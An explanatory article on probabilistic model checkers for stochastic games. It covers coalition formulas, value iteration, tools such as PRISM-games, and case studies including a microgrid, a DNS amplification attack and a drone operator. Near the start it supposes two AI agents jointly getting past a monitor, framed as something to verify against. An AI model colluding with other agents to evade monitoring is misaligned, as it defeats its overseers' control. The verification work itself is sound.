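# What Probabilistic Model Checkers for Stochastic Games Can Verify About AI Agents

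## How a model checker reaches a verdict about a game

A probabilistic model checker is a program that analyses systems in which chance plays a part. It can calculate, for example, how likely a network is to lose a message or how long a protocol takes in the worst case. The user supplies a mathematical model and a property, which is a statement about the model in a formal language. The model describes the situations the system can be in, the choices available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next. The program analyses the whole model, whereas a simulation would run it many times and average the results, and it returns true, false or a number. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct and found this hard when several processes ran at once. Engineers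 have since applied it to wireless protocols, pacemakers, spacecraft designs and robots.

Some questions involve more than one decision maker. A network defender wants to know which guarantees hold whatever an attacker does. Someone running AI agents may want to know whether two of them could together get past a monitor, however the monitor behaves. Such questions call for a stochastic game, a model that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s. Model checkers began to handle these games in the 2010s.

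### Models with no, one or several decision makers

A state is one complete situation the model can be in, and the state space is the set of all states. Models differ in who decides how play moves from one state to the next.

In a Markov chain, the next state is determined by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. A working machine with a 1% chance of breaking down overnight is a Markov chain with two states, working and broken. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds one decision maker, who picks an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. An example is a robot that chooses to go north but may meet an obstacle and stay where it is. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) treats a Markov chain as an MDP with a single choice in every state. A game extends an MDP by having several players make the choices.

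In each state of a turn-based game, only one player chooses an action. *PRISM-games* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017) gives the example of three robots that take turns moving around a grid of six squares. Each robot picks a direction, but obstacles may send it somewhere else, and one of the squares has room for only one robot at a time. A state records the three positions and whose turn it is, so there are at most 6 × 6 × 6 × 3 = 648 states. A fourth robot raises the maximum to 5,184. This growth in the number of states is the main practical limit on the method.

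In a concurrent game, the players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player could look before choosing, she would win every round. When both choose at once, the best either can do is to show heads half the time, and on average nobody gains. Concurrent games are closer to how independent agents act, but they take more computation to solve because the model checker has to solve a small optimisation problem for each state.

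A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does after every possible history of play, possibly at random. For example, "Go east until blocked twice, then go north" is a strategy for a robot. A strategy is memoryless if it depends only on the current state. Once every player's strategy is fixed, only chance remains, and the game becomes a Markov chain. If all but one player's strategies are fixed, it becomes an MDP.

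A coalition is a set of players who act together, such as robots 1 and 2 against robot 3. For the properties discussed here, the checker turns a game of many players into a game between two, the coalition and everyone else. This is a harsh test because the checker treats the players outside the coalition as one opponent with a perfect common plan, even if they are actually indifferent to the coalition or at odds with one another.

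### The formula for what a coalition can guarantee

PRISM-games is the best-known program for such questions. It is a free extension of the model checker PRISM, and its property language builds on rPATL, a logic that Chen, Forejt and colleagues defined in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*. The formula that matters most for the later cases is

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥p [ F goal ]

The formula is easiest to read from the right. "F goal" is the event that play eventually reaches a state labelled "goal". "P≥p" requires that this event have probability at least p. The double brackets enclose a coalition C, and the whole formula is true in a state if the players in C can first choose strategies that meet the requirement from that state, whatever strategies the remaining players then choose. Parker (2024) describes this condition as "regardless of the strategies of other players" in the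 lecture slides *PRISM-games*.

Small changes to the formula express other properties. "F≤10 goal" sets a limit of ten steps, "¬hazard U goal" requires the goal to be reached before any hazard, and "G ¬hazard" requires that no hazard ever occurs. If the user writes "Pmax=?" in place of the threshold, the program returns the highest probability that the coalition can guarantee, which is usually more informative than a yes or a no. The operator R handles expected rewards or costs, such as the time or energy accumulated on the way to a goal. The user has to decide what value to give a run that never reaches the goal. Infinity is the natural value for an algorithm's running time. Zero may suit a reward meant to encourage good behaviour, because a player then gains nothing by stalling. For resource use, the value is the amount the run has consumed.

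Formulas can also be nested. For example, a user can ask for the fastest way for two robots to finish a joint task, provided that throughout the task one of them can get back to base within ten steps with probability at least 0.99. The model checker first finds the states where the inner condition holds and labels them. It then uses that label like any other when it evaluates the outer formula.

A true formula establishes that the coalition can secure the goal, not that it will. A 2017 overview by Kwiatkowska and colleagues uses a single player to explain the difference between checking a property and synthesising a strategy. If the player represents a hostile environment, the user wants to verify that the property holds whatever the player does. If the player represents the navigation system of a car that has not yet been built, the user wants the program to produce a strategy under which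 the property holds, and can then install that strategy as the controller. In a game, the two tasks use mostly the same methods, because the model checker shows that a coalition can reach its goal by finding strategies that do so. The guarantee covers a system that runs the synthesised strategy, but not an existing agent that chooses its actions by its own rules.

### A game worked by hand

An example with two agents, A and B, shows the difference. Play starts in state s0, where A has two ways to attempt a task. If A chooses "ask", the task is done with probability 0.9, and play moves to state s1 with probability 0.1. If A chooses "skip", the task is done with probability 0.6 and fails with probability 0.4. In s1, B chooses between "block", which makes the task fail with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns play to s0, and "wait", which always returns play to s0. A wants the task done, and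 B wants to prevent it. What is the highest probability of finishing the task that A can guarantee?

The standard method is value iteration. The program assigns each state a number, 1 for "done" and 0 for everything else, and then updates the numbers in rounds. Parker's *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* gives the update rule. For each action, the program averages the previous round's numbers over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. A state then gets the highest of these averages if it belongs to the maximising player, or the lowest if it belongs to the minimising player.

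In round 1, "ask" has value 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and "skip" has value 0.6, so s0 gets 0.9. Both of B's actions in s1 lead only to states whose values were still 0, so s1 stays at 0. In round 2, "block" has value 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and "wait" has value 0.9, so B chooses "block" and s1 gets 0.45. In round 3, this raises the value of A's "ask" to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945.

| Round | Value of s0 | Value of s1 |
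|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.945 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.945 | 0.4725 |
| 5 | 0.94725 | 0.4725 |

The value of s0 after three rounds is the best chance A can guarantee of finishing within three moves, so it exactly answers the question with "F≤3". The question without a time limit needs the limit of these values, which algebra gives directly in this small game. If A always asks and B always blocks, the value v of s0 satisfies v = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × v, so v = 0.9/0.95 = 18/19, or about 0.947. The values approach this limit from below but never reach it. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) points out that a small change from one round to the next does not prove that the values are close to the limit. In this game, the value of s0 does not change between rounds 1 and 2, yet it is still almost 0.05 too low. The next case, which involves households,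 will need a safer rule for when to stop.

So the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ P≥0.94 [ F done ] is true in s0, but it is false with 0.95 in place of 0.94. The computation also produces optimal strategies, "always ask" for A and "always block" for B. Both are memoryless and deterministic. Parker's paper notes that such optimal strategies always exist for turn-based games in which one side wants to reach a goal, so checking only strategies of this kind is enough. Here they form four pairs. "Ask" against "block" reaches the goal with probability 18/19, "ask" against "wait" with probability 1, and "skip" with probability 0.6 whatever B does. If A always asks, B cannot bring the probability below 18/19 with a more complicated strategy, such as blocking the first time and waiting afterwards, choosing at random, or counting A's past requests.

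The answer depends on who is in the coalition. If A and B work together, A asks, B waits, and the task gets done with probability 1. If A is alone in the coalition, it can guarantee a probability of 18/19. If the coalition is empty, meaning the model's owner can count on neither agent, the guaranteed probability is 0.6, since A might skip. This 0.6 is the right figure to quote for an existing agent A whose habits nobody has established. Knowing an agent's habits would change the model. For example, if B were known to choose between its two actions by a fair coin, B would no longer be a player, the game would become an MDP, and A's best chance would rise to 36/37, about 0.973.

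### The programs that do this

PRISM-games was first released in February 2012, according to PRISM's news page. Version 3.0 added concurrent games in 2020, along with Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Version 3.2.2 followed in January 2026. PRISM, the parent program, is released separately and reached version 4.11 in October 2026, according to its download page.

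*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a joint survey by the developers of many such tools, lists three other programs for stochastic games under active development. Tempest extends Storm, a fast general-purpose model checker that reached version 1.13.0 in May 2026 (Storm, 2026), and specialises in strategies that leave a player as much freedom as possible. Where possible, PET explores only the parts of a model that affect the answer. EPMC also handles questions about what the players know. All three read the PRISM-games modelling language. Two older programs, GIST and GAVS+, are no longer maintained.

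The survey timed most of these programs on turn-based games, with one processor core, 8 GB of memory and a limit of ten minutes. Tempest was usually faster than PRISM-games when both stored every state separately. Only PRISM-games in its symbolic mode, which stores regular state spaces in compressed form, solved the largest game, which has 17 million states, and it took under two minutes. On its own set of test games, *Playing Games with your PET* (2024) reports several wrong answers from both PRISM-games and Tempest, whose ordinary value iteration does not strictly guarantee accuracy. PET does provide this guarantee, because it computes a lower and an upper bound.

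### What the verdict covers

Kwiatkowska's *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* defines probabilistic model checking as a procedure for establishing whether a property holds "in a probabilistic model". The verdict therefore covers every strategy built from the actions listed in the model, given its listed states and probabilities, but nothing outside that model.

No amount of testing could support a claim about "every strategy", because a tester sees only what the agents happened to do, and a rare and damaging combination of moves may never come up. But the verdict applies to the agents only if the model describes them accurately. If B has a third option in s1 that the modeller overlooked, and it makes the task fail for certain, the value of s1 drops to 0 and A can guarantee only 0.9. If the model includes all of B's options but "ask" succeeds 80% of the time instead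 of 90%, A can guarantee only 8/9, about 0.889. In either case, the earlier verdict that A can guarantee at least 0.94 is still correct for the earlier model but false for the two agents.

The model also specifies what each player can see. Parker's slides describe a game in which two investors decide when to put money into a stock market, and the market decides whether to bar them. In the turn-based version, the market sees the investors' decisions before making its own, and the profit they can guarantee is unrealistically low. In the concurrent version, the market chooses without seeing their decisions, and the investors can guarantee more. The program's result is correct for each version, but someone has to know enough about markets to choose the right one.

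Evidence that a model matches the real system has to come from outside the model checker. The applications that Kwiatkowska and colleagues survey include a model of a signalling pathway in cells, whose predictions biologists later confirmed in the laboratory, and a planner for underwater vehicles that did better than hand-designed plans in a trial at sea. For Bluetooth, researchers built several Markov chains of more than ten billion states each, partly to find out how much their modelling assumptions affected the results. They could work from a specification that set out what a device may send and when it chooses at random. An agent that learned its behaviour has no such specification, so the modeller has to get the states, actions and probabilities from another source.

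## Households sharing a power supply

A protocol for sharing electricity has written rules, so a modeller can take the states, choices and probabilities directly from them. In 2012, Chen and colleagues used such a protocol to build one of their first large games, a model of a microgrid. A microgrid is a neighbourhood that meets its own demand from local sources such as wind and solar power, and it works well only if its households don't all use electricity at the same time. *Influence of variable supply and load flexibility on Demand-Side Management* (Hildmann and Saffre, 2011) proposed a protocol under which households hold back when demand is high. In simulations, peak demand and total cost fell significantly if every household followed the protocol. Chen and colleagues asked how much a household could gain by ignoring it.

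### From protocol to game

The model covers three days of 16 time steps each, so each step represents an hour and a half. In every step, a distribution manager contacts one household at random. If that household has no job running, it may want to start one. The code in PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* sets the probability of this at about 27% in the early morning and 91% in the evening. A new job lasts one to four steps, with each length equally likely.

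The price of running a job for one step is the number of jobs running in the neighbourhood at the time, so two jobs cost 4 in total and three cost 9. Under the protocol, a household starts its new job if the price is within an agreed limit, and otherwise starts it only with an agreed probability. Chen and colleagues set the limit at 1.5. A household pays 1 if it runs a job alone and 2 if one neighbour is also running a job, so the agreed probability applies whenever anyone else is running a job. In the code, a household that doesn't start its job loses it, although it may get another the next time the manager contacts it.

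In each step its job runs, a household earns a benefit of 1 divided by the price. Chen and colleagues measure the total benefit it can expect over the three days.

In the game version of the protocol, each household is a player whose only choice is whether to follow the protocol or start a new job anyway when the price is above the limit. Everything else remains random. The manager contacts only one household per step, so two households never decide at the same time, and a turn-based game can model the protocol without distorting it.

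The table shows how the game grows. A transition is one possible move from one state to another. The last column gives the best probability, to the nearest 0.05, of starting a job above the limit for a neighbourhood where everyone complies.

| Households | States | Transitions | Best starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,302 | 8,328 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 33,528 | 82,560 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 178,272 | 473,088 | 0.7 |
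| 5 | 743,904 | 2,145,120 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 2,384,369 | 7,260,756 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 6,241,312 | 19,678,246 | 0.6 |

The program could handle at most seven households on a computer with 32 GB of memory. The seven-household game took up about 20 GB. Time was less of a problem, since the program built the game in three and a half minutes and checked it in just under 18 minutes.

Chen and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but judging by the code, it is slower than that. Only one job can start in each step and none lasts longer than four steps, so at most four jobs can run at once, however many households there are. Each additional household therefore multiplies the number of states by a smaller factor, from 6.3 for the third household down to 2.6 for the seventh.

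### What a household gains by ignoring the limit

The property asks for the highest expected benefit that a coalition C can guarantee by the end of the third day:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ Rmax=? [ F time=max_time ]

Chen and colleagues evaluated the formula for coalitions of every size, from one household to the whole neighbourhood, and divided each result by the number of households in C. They found that single households and small coalitions could guarantee more per household than any larger coalition. In *Automated Game-theoretic Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Parker (2012) calls this a "strong incentive to deviate". The published results are plotted on a chart, but PRISM's output gives some exact values. One household out of four can guarantee itself a benefit of 11.79, and one out of six can guarantee 8.46. The run for four households took 17.5 seconds.

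These values are minimums. In this version of the game, the other households may also ignore the limit, and the model checker calculates each value as if they do whatever is worst for the coalition. A household whose neighbours comply would do at least as well. A minimum is suitable evidence of a temptation to ignore the limit, because the household can count on getting at least that much.

The comparison between one household and a large coalition is less reliable. In their 2012 paper, Chen and colleagues define a coalition's benefit as the sum of its members' benefits. In both the code and the longest account of the study, Aistis Simaitis's 2013 doctoral thesis, the coalition instead earns 1 divided by the price once per step if at least one of its members is running a job. If three households all run jobs in the same step, each earns 1/3 when measured singly, but they earn only 1/3 between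 them, or 1/9 each, when measured as a coalition. A large coalition therefore gets a lower score per household even if its members behave exactly as they would alone.

The game with two households isolates this effect. The best starting probability is 1, so complying with the limit and ignoring it are the same behaviour, and neither household can gain by deviating. Yet one household on its own still scores higher than the average of the pair, so some of the advantage on the chart must come from the scoring.

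Households still have an incentive to start jobs that the protocol requires them to give up, and a selfish household would do so. A household always earns something from a job it runs and nothing from one it gives up, and every household with a running job pays the higher price.

### The penalty

Chen and colleagues proposed fixing this by letting the distribution manager cancel one job per step if the cost exceeds the limit. They report that the whole neighbourhood acting together then does best, and small coalitions can no longer guarantee themselves more by deviating. According to PRISM, this penalty reduces the benefit that a single deviator can guarantee among six households from 8.46 to 6.02, a drop of 29%. The corresponding PRISM figures with the penalty are 6.96 for one household out of five and 15.37 for one out of two.

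The two figures for six households come from slightly different games. According to PRISM's notes on the model files, the households outside the coalition follow the protocol in the version with the penalty. This can only help a deviator, so the penalty alone reduces the deviator's payoff by at least 29%.

It is harder to conclude that a household no longer benefits from deviating. The code allows the manager to cancel any running job or none, and the manager is not a member of the coalition. The model checker therefore computes the coalition's result for the manager choices that hurt it most. So 6.02 is again the least that a deviating household could expect, but showing that it has nothing to gain requires the most it could expect. A manager that picked a job at random would sometimes cancel a compliant neighbour's job instead, and the deviator would lose less.

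According to the same notes, the benchmark for compliant households comes from a model in which the manager never cancels a job. But compliant households also sometimes start jobs above the limit, and a real manager might cancel those. A fairer test would fix the manager's rule for choosing a job and compare a compliant household with a deviating one under that rule. This would need only a small change to the code.

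### Why the question suited the tool

The protocol suits model checking because it has few players, its rules fit on a page or two of code, and its designers had already defined a household's benefit as a number. The question also concerned every possible deviation from the protocol. Hildmann and Saffre simulated households that complied, but simulating households that don't comply requires guessing how they will deviate.

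With four households, the game has 178,272 states and 256,416 choices. No state has more than two choices, so 78,144 states have exactly two. Each household chooses in a quarter of these, or 19,536, which gives it 2 to the power of 19,536 strategies, not counting those that use memory or chance. Value iteration finds the best of them without trying each one.

However, all these strategies are combinations of a single kind of deviation. A household in the model cannot save a job for a cheaper hour, split it into shorter ones or lie about its length. Each household can also see the whole state, including how long its neighbours' jobs will last, which a real household would probably not know.

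Chen and colleagues establish that the rules reward a household for ignoring the limit, if it values electricity as the model assumes. They report no trial with real households, and they took the demand curve from Hildmann and Saffre, whose evidence for the protocol's benefits came from simulation. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also described the case as an analysis of a protocol when they returned to it in 2017. The original study therefore doesn't establish whether people would notice the reward or bother to override their appliances for it. A designer can still act on the finding before anyone installs the system.

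### When to stop calculating

PRISM-games calculates such figures by value iteration, stopping when no state's value has changed by more than a small threshold since the previous round. Chen and colleagues tried this test with both absolute and relative changes, and point out that neither version guarantees a correct result.

A small example shows how badly the test can fail. A machine is out of order. Each day, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone repairs it for good and a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone scraps it. Otherwise nothing changes. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the probability that the machine ends up repaired is 0.5. Value iteration starts from 0 and applies this rule in every round:

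new value = 0.001 + 0.998 × old value

The first round gives 0.001 and the second gives 0.001998. With a threshold of 0.001, the program stops after the second round and reports about 0.002. With a threshold of one millionth, it continues until round 3,452, and its answer is still wrong by about 0.0005, or 500 times the threshold. The estimate changes little between rounds only because the machine's situation rarely changes.

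Such errors also occur in practice. In a 2021 benchmark run, Saarland University used PRISM with a threshold of one millionth to calculate an expected time in an MDP of the FireWire protocol. The relative error was about 0.00017, or 170 times the threshold.

Newer algorithms, such as the one in PET, also calculate an upper bound. They start it at 1, which no probability can exceed, and update it by the same rule. The two bounds for the broken machine develop as follows.

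| Round | Last change | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000998 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.00082 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.00014 | 0.432 | 0.568 |
| 3,452 | 0.000001 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |

The true value always lies between the bounds, so the program can stop when the gap is as small as the user requires. In round 2, the gap is still so wide that the bounds barely narrow down the value. If the user asks only whether the probability is at least 0.4, the program can answer yes by round 1,000, because the lower bound has already passed 0.4.

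In some models, the upper bound never falls to the true value. Suppose a player can either wait, which changes nothing, or make one attempt that succeeds with probability 0.5. The true value is 0.5, since waiting forever achieves nothing. But each update takes the higher of the two actions' values, and the value it uses for waiting is the previous upper bound, so the bound stays at 1. A model checker can fix this by finding the groups of states in which play could stay forever and lowering their upper bounds to the best value the player can get by leaving.

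In an MDP, a program can find these groups before it starts and merge each into a single state. In a game, the opponent also influences whether play stays in a group, and the exits the opponent will allow depend on values that the program is still calculating. In 2020, Kittiphon Phalakarn and colleagues developed a method with two bounds for stochastic games. PRISM's *Publications* lists it among several extensions of PRISM-games.

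Ordinary value iteration approaches a probability from below, so stopping early understates what the coalition can achieve. This error is cautious if the coalition consists of a system's own components, but dangerous if it consists of attackers.

The microgrid figures are largely safe from this problem because the model contains a clock. A time step involves at most three moves, so a run ends after at most 144 moves. After a fixed number of rounds, there is no more benefit to count, so the values are final apart from rounding. The measurements by Chen and colleagues fit this, since lowering the threshold below 0.0001 did not increase the number of rounds. The flaws in the microgrid comparison come from the scoring and the assumptions about the manager, so a more accurate algorithm would leave them unchanged.

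### Other algorithms and the difficulty of the problem

Strategy iteration also avoids the stopping problem. The program starts with any strategy for the coalition and calculates the opponent's best reply, which only requires solving an MDP. It then switches the coalition's action in any state where another would do better, and repeats the process. In the game with agents A and B from the previous section, suppose A starts with "skip", which is worth 0.6. B's best reply in s1 is to block, which makes s1 worth 0.3. "Ask" would then be worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, so A switches. With A always asking and B always blocking, the value is 18/19 and no further switch helps. The process always ends because there are finitely many memoryless strategies and each switch is an improvement. The result is exact if the arithmetic is exact.

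A third approach, quadratic programming, expresses the whole game as one optimisation problem in which some unknowns are multiplied together. In a 2022 paper, Jan Křetínský and colleagues compared existing and new algorithms for turn-based games, and they extended PRISM-games to do so, according to PRISM.

Computer scientists also classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input in the worst case. An MDP can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For turn-based games, Chen and colleagues proved a weaker result. They showed that checking most rPATL formulas is in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems where both a "yes" and a "no" have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here, the proof of a "yes" is a memoryless strategy for the coalition, and the proof of a "no" is a strategy for the opponent.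 Fixing the coalition's strategy turns the game into an MDP. The theorem does not provide a fast way to find either strategy. In 2017, Kwiatkowska and colleagues still gave the same bounds for MDPs and games.

Formulas that count a run as zero reward if it never reaches the goal are harder to check, because the best strategy may depend on how much the player has already collected. Suppose a player can stop and keep its points, or try for one more point with a 30% risk of never finishing. With two points it should continue, because 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 is more than 2, but with three it should stop, because 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 is less than 3. The strategy therefore needs a memory of past rewards, and in the worst case the range of totals it must distinguish grows exponentially with the size of the game. This raises the problem to the complexity class NEXP ∩ coNEXP, where proofs may be exponentially long.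 The microgrid avoids this difficulty because every run reaches the end of the third day.

Value iteration can also be slow on a tiny model. Suppose a player must toss 30 heads in a row before it can attempt its goal, and each tail sends it back to the start. The model has little more than 30 states, but the player needs about two billion tosses on average, and value iteration needs roughly as many rounds to get close to the answer. The examples that Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed were much easier. Solution time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, and the number of players affected it only by changing the number of states.

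## Attackers, human operators and software users

The microgrid is one of many problems that researchers have modelled as stochastic games. In July 2026, PRISM's list of publications on PRISM-games had 87 entries. Judging by their order, titles and one-line descriptions, 33 apply the tool to a particular problem, 26 build new methods or programs on it, and 17 develop its underlying techniques. Most of the other 11 describe the tool or give an overview.

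Seven of the 33 applications concern cloud computing or edge computing, in which small data centres near users take over work from their devices. Six concern software that adapts itself, four concern robots and drones, and three concern security. The rest cover subjects such as satellites, outsourcing contracts and the spread of opinions in social networks. Of the 33, 28 have no author who also wrote one of the four papers introducing the tool, so outsiders can evidently use it. But some groups produced several applications each. Kaustabha Ray wrote or co-wrote all six entries on edge computing, and David Garlan co-wrote seven others, including all six on self-adaptive software. Some studies also appear twice, as a conference paper and as a journal article.

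The games usually have few players. Of the seven case studies that Kwiatkowska and colleagues measured in 2017, five had two players. The exceptions were the microgrid, with up to seven, and a team-formation protocol, with up to five. A two-player game suits a conflict between an attacker and a defender, or between a controller and its environment.

The table compares four cases from different fields.

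| Case | Players | States | Question | Main result | Source of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a name server | Attacker; defender with server | 773,906 | Attacker's best payoff | Attack for two rounds, pause for one | Earlier measurements and assumed rates |
| Drone mission | Drone; human operator | 6,251 | Shortest expected mission | About 3,500 time units if the operator keeps every route choice | Invented, following known trends |
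| Self-adaptive software | Software; its surroundings | Not given in the 2017 overview | Resilience; best time to adapt | Adaptation strategies | Not given in the 2017 overview |
| Users of an online service | Company; user | 65 | Best chance of a successful visit | 51% | Frequencies in the company's logs |

### An attack on a name server

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates internet names into numeric addresses. Deshpande, Katsaros and colleagues modelled an attack that floods a DNS server in *Stochastic Game-Based Analysis of the DNS Bandwidth Amplification Attack*. The attacker uses hijacked computers to send short queries to other DNS servers, with the victim's address as the return address. A 60-byte query can produce a 4,380-byte answer, so a modest number of queries can fill the victim's connection with unrequested answers.

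In each round of the game, the attacker uses between 0 and 100 hijacked computers, in steps of 20. The defender can filter the traffic, drop packets at random, have legitimate clients retry more often, combine retries with either of the other two measures, or do nothing. Chance then determines whether the next packet is legitimate and whether it gets through. A run lasts 15 rounds. After attacking three times in a row, the attacker has to pause for two rounds to prepare.

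Deshpande and colleagues tried two definitions of the attacker's payoff, and PRISM-games took about a minute to solve the game for each. In both solutions the attacker uses all 100 computers for two rounds and then pauses for one, which avoids the longer pause. It attacks three times in a row only at the end, when it has no later rounds to lose.

The defender's strategy depends on the payoff. If the attacker wants the server to receive many unwanted packets and few legitimate ones, the published defence is mostly random drops combined with retries. If the attacker wants to block as many legitimate packets as possible per hijacked computer, it is filtering alone.

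The published rates are simple enough to check by hand. With 100 hijacked computers, unwanted traffic arrives at the equivalent of about 15,300 packets per second and legitimate traffic at 100, while the connection can carry 458. Each retry doubles the legitimate traffic, so six retries multiply it by 64. The table gives the result for three defences at their strongest settings.

| Defence | Unwanted packets received per second | Legitimate packets received per second | Share of legitimate packets received |
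|---|---|---|---|
| Random drops with retries | 153 | 64 | 1% |
| Filtering | 407 | 51 | 51% |
| Filtering with retries | 51 | 407 | 6% |

On these figures, filtering with retries is clearly the best defence against an attacker who wants many unwanted packets and few legitimate ones to arrive. Yet the published strategy uses random drops with retries in 8 of the 11 rounds with an attack. In the other three, it filters with retries but doesn't use the strongest filter available. This may be because the payoff subtracts legitimate packets, which makes some rewards negative, whereas Kwiatkowska and colleagues define rewards in PRISM-games as non-negative.

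The other published defence does follow from the rates, since filtering alone lets through the largest share of legitimate packets. But this payoff counts every lost copy of a packet as a loss, so the model checker rejects filtering with retries. A server owner who wants clients to get answers would probably choose filtering with retries. The 407 legitimate packets that then arrive each second are copies of only 100 originals, so about four copies of each get through on average, while filtering alone delivers only half of the originals.

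Deshpande and colleagues took the accuracy of the filters, the packet sizes and the server's bandwidth from earlier publications. They assumed values for the rate of legitimate traffic and the number of answers each hijacked computer triggers. They left comparing the model with a real network or a network simulator to future work.

They also let both players see the whole state, which they consider pessimistic for the defender because a real attacker would know less. But seeing the whole state also helps the defender, who moves second in each round and knows the exact size of the attack. A concurrent game would remove this advantage. Baouya, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Security Risk Assessment of the RabbitMQ Protocol through Concurrent Stochastic Games*, used such games to analyze RabbitMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs and devices. They published their model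 and property files, so others can rerun the analysis.

### A drone and its operator

An attacker in a security model is hostile by definition. A human operator usually wants the mission to succeed but gets tired, makes mistakes and changes plans for reasons the modeller didn't foresee. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) compared several ways of modelling such an operator in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*.

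In their example, a drone watches a network of roads with six points of interest. The drone mostly flies itself, while the operator steers the camera. If the picture is bad, the drone circles and the operator tries again. At three of the points, the operator can also choose the next road. Some roads pass through restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary may detect the drone.

Feng and colleagues first gave the operator fixed probabilities, which makes the model an MDP. The operator's workload is equally likely to be low or high, and a high workload lowers the chance of a good picture. After a certain number of pictures, fatigue lowers that chance further. The resulting MDPs have around 60,000 states.

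With fixed probabilities, the program can plan for a particular person. Suppose the drone has to visit three of the points using as little fuel as possible. The best route uses 8 units of fuel with an operator who always avoids restricted zones, and 5 with an operator whose habits lead the drone through one.

The program can also calculate the trade-off between mission time and safety. For one set of operator characteristics, the drone could finish in about 400 time units if it entered restricted zones 0.75 times on average. To avoid them entirely, it needed at least 1,040 time units. These are two points on a Pareto curve, the set of results where neither goal can improve without worsening the other. The operator picks a point on the curve, and the program produces a flight plan for it.

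Fixed probabilities are hard to justify if an operator may change the mission at any time. Feng and colleagues therefore made the operator a second player who could choose any road at the three points. This model is too pessimistic, because its worst case is an operator who sends the drone round in circles to keep it from finishing. They then added a probability that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. When this probability was zero, the expected mission time was about 3,500 units, far longer than with fixed habits. When the operator left at least 40% of the choices to the drone, the times on their chart were between 300 and 500 units.

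They also describe a compromise. Suppose an operator has three roads to choose from, and training records show that she never takes the first more than half the time. The modeller can let her choose any mixture of roads within this limit. The drone's plan then works for every operator who stays within the limit, but not for one who exceeds it. A looser limit covers more operators but makes the guaranteed mission time longer.

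Computing a Pareto curve takes much more work than computing the value of a single goal, because for each state the program has to store the whole range of achievable combinations instead of one number, and combine these ranges in every round. In the measurements by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the drone game had only 6,251 states, about a thousandth as many as the microgrid with seven households, but its curve took 11 minutes at low accuracy and 15 at higher accuracy. The microgrid's single value took just under 18 minutes.

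Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators and call their numbers "fictional". They chose the numbers to fit trends in published research, such as a study in which people watching for rare signals responded less often after as little as three minutes. The results therefore show how fatigue or skill would affect a mission if operators behaved like the model. *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016) uses the same road-surveillance scenario.

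### Software that adapts itself

Self-adaptive software changes its structure or behaviour while it runs, for example by starting another server when demand rises. Its problem is similar to the drone's, but the unpredictable party is the software's surroundings. Demand may rise, a component may fail or an attacker may appear. If the modeller treats the surroundings as an opponent, the checker can calculate how well the software performs under the worst conditions the model allows.

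Javier Cámara, David Garlan and their colleagues have worked on such games since 2013, according to PRISM's list. A 2014 paper deals with the delay between a decision to adapt and its effect. A server that takes several minutes to start may not be ready until a surge in demand has passed, so the software has to act on what might happen next. Later papers add people to the model to study when the software should involve them or explain its decisions to them.

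Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention one concrete system, a program that manages networks of sensors in renewable energy plants. They report that researchers used games to evaluate its resilience and to produce strategies for adapting in advance. Their summary doesn't give the size of the game or the source of its probabilities.

A synthesised strategy is unusually easy to use in self-adaptive software, because the software already has a component that decides when to adapt, and its developers can make that component follow the strategy. The guarantee then depends on whether the software's environment stays within the model's limits. Nobody programs an operator or a customer, so the modeller has to predict how they will behave.

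### Games learned from users' records

In 2024, Paul Kobialka and colleagues used companies' detailed records of what their customers did to build the only game that PRISM describes as learned from data. They wanted to find out where users give up on a service, and studied GrepS, a company that tests job applicants' programming skills, and a bank's loan applications.

Each record lists the events of one user's visit in order. The learning program arranges the visits in a tree, so that visits with the same beginning share a branch, and counts how many users took each branch. It then compares what users did after different points in the tree, and merges two points into one state if the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Finally, it converts the counts into probabilities.

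The process is only partly automatic. The researchers used their own knowledge and a GrepS developer's help to decide which events the company controls and which the user does. They also had to choose how readily the program merges states, and they report that the GrepS findings depend strongly on this setting.

The game for GrepS has 65 states. The company succeeds if the user completes all the tasks and shares the results with the employer. The user is the opponent and picks the least helpful of the recorded actions. In a version with a limited number of steps, the company could guarantee success with a probability of at most 51%.

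The analysis also ranked the points where better guidance would make the most difference. The point where users decide whether to share their results ranked first, because a quarter of all recorded users dropped out directly afterwards. GrepS had already discovered this weakness and started following up with users by hand. The company had not known that the second-ranked point, the first programming task, was also a weakness.

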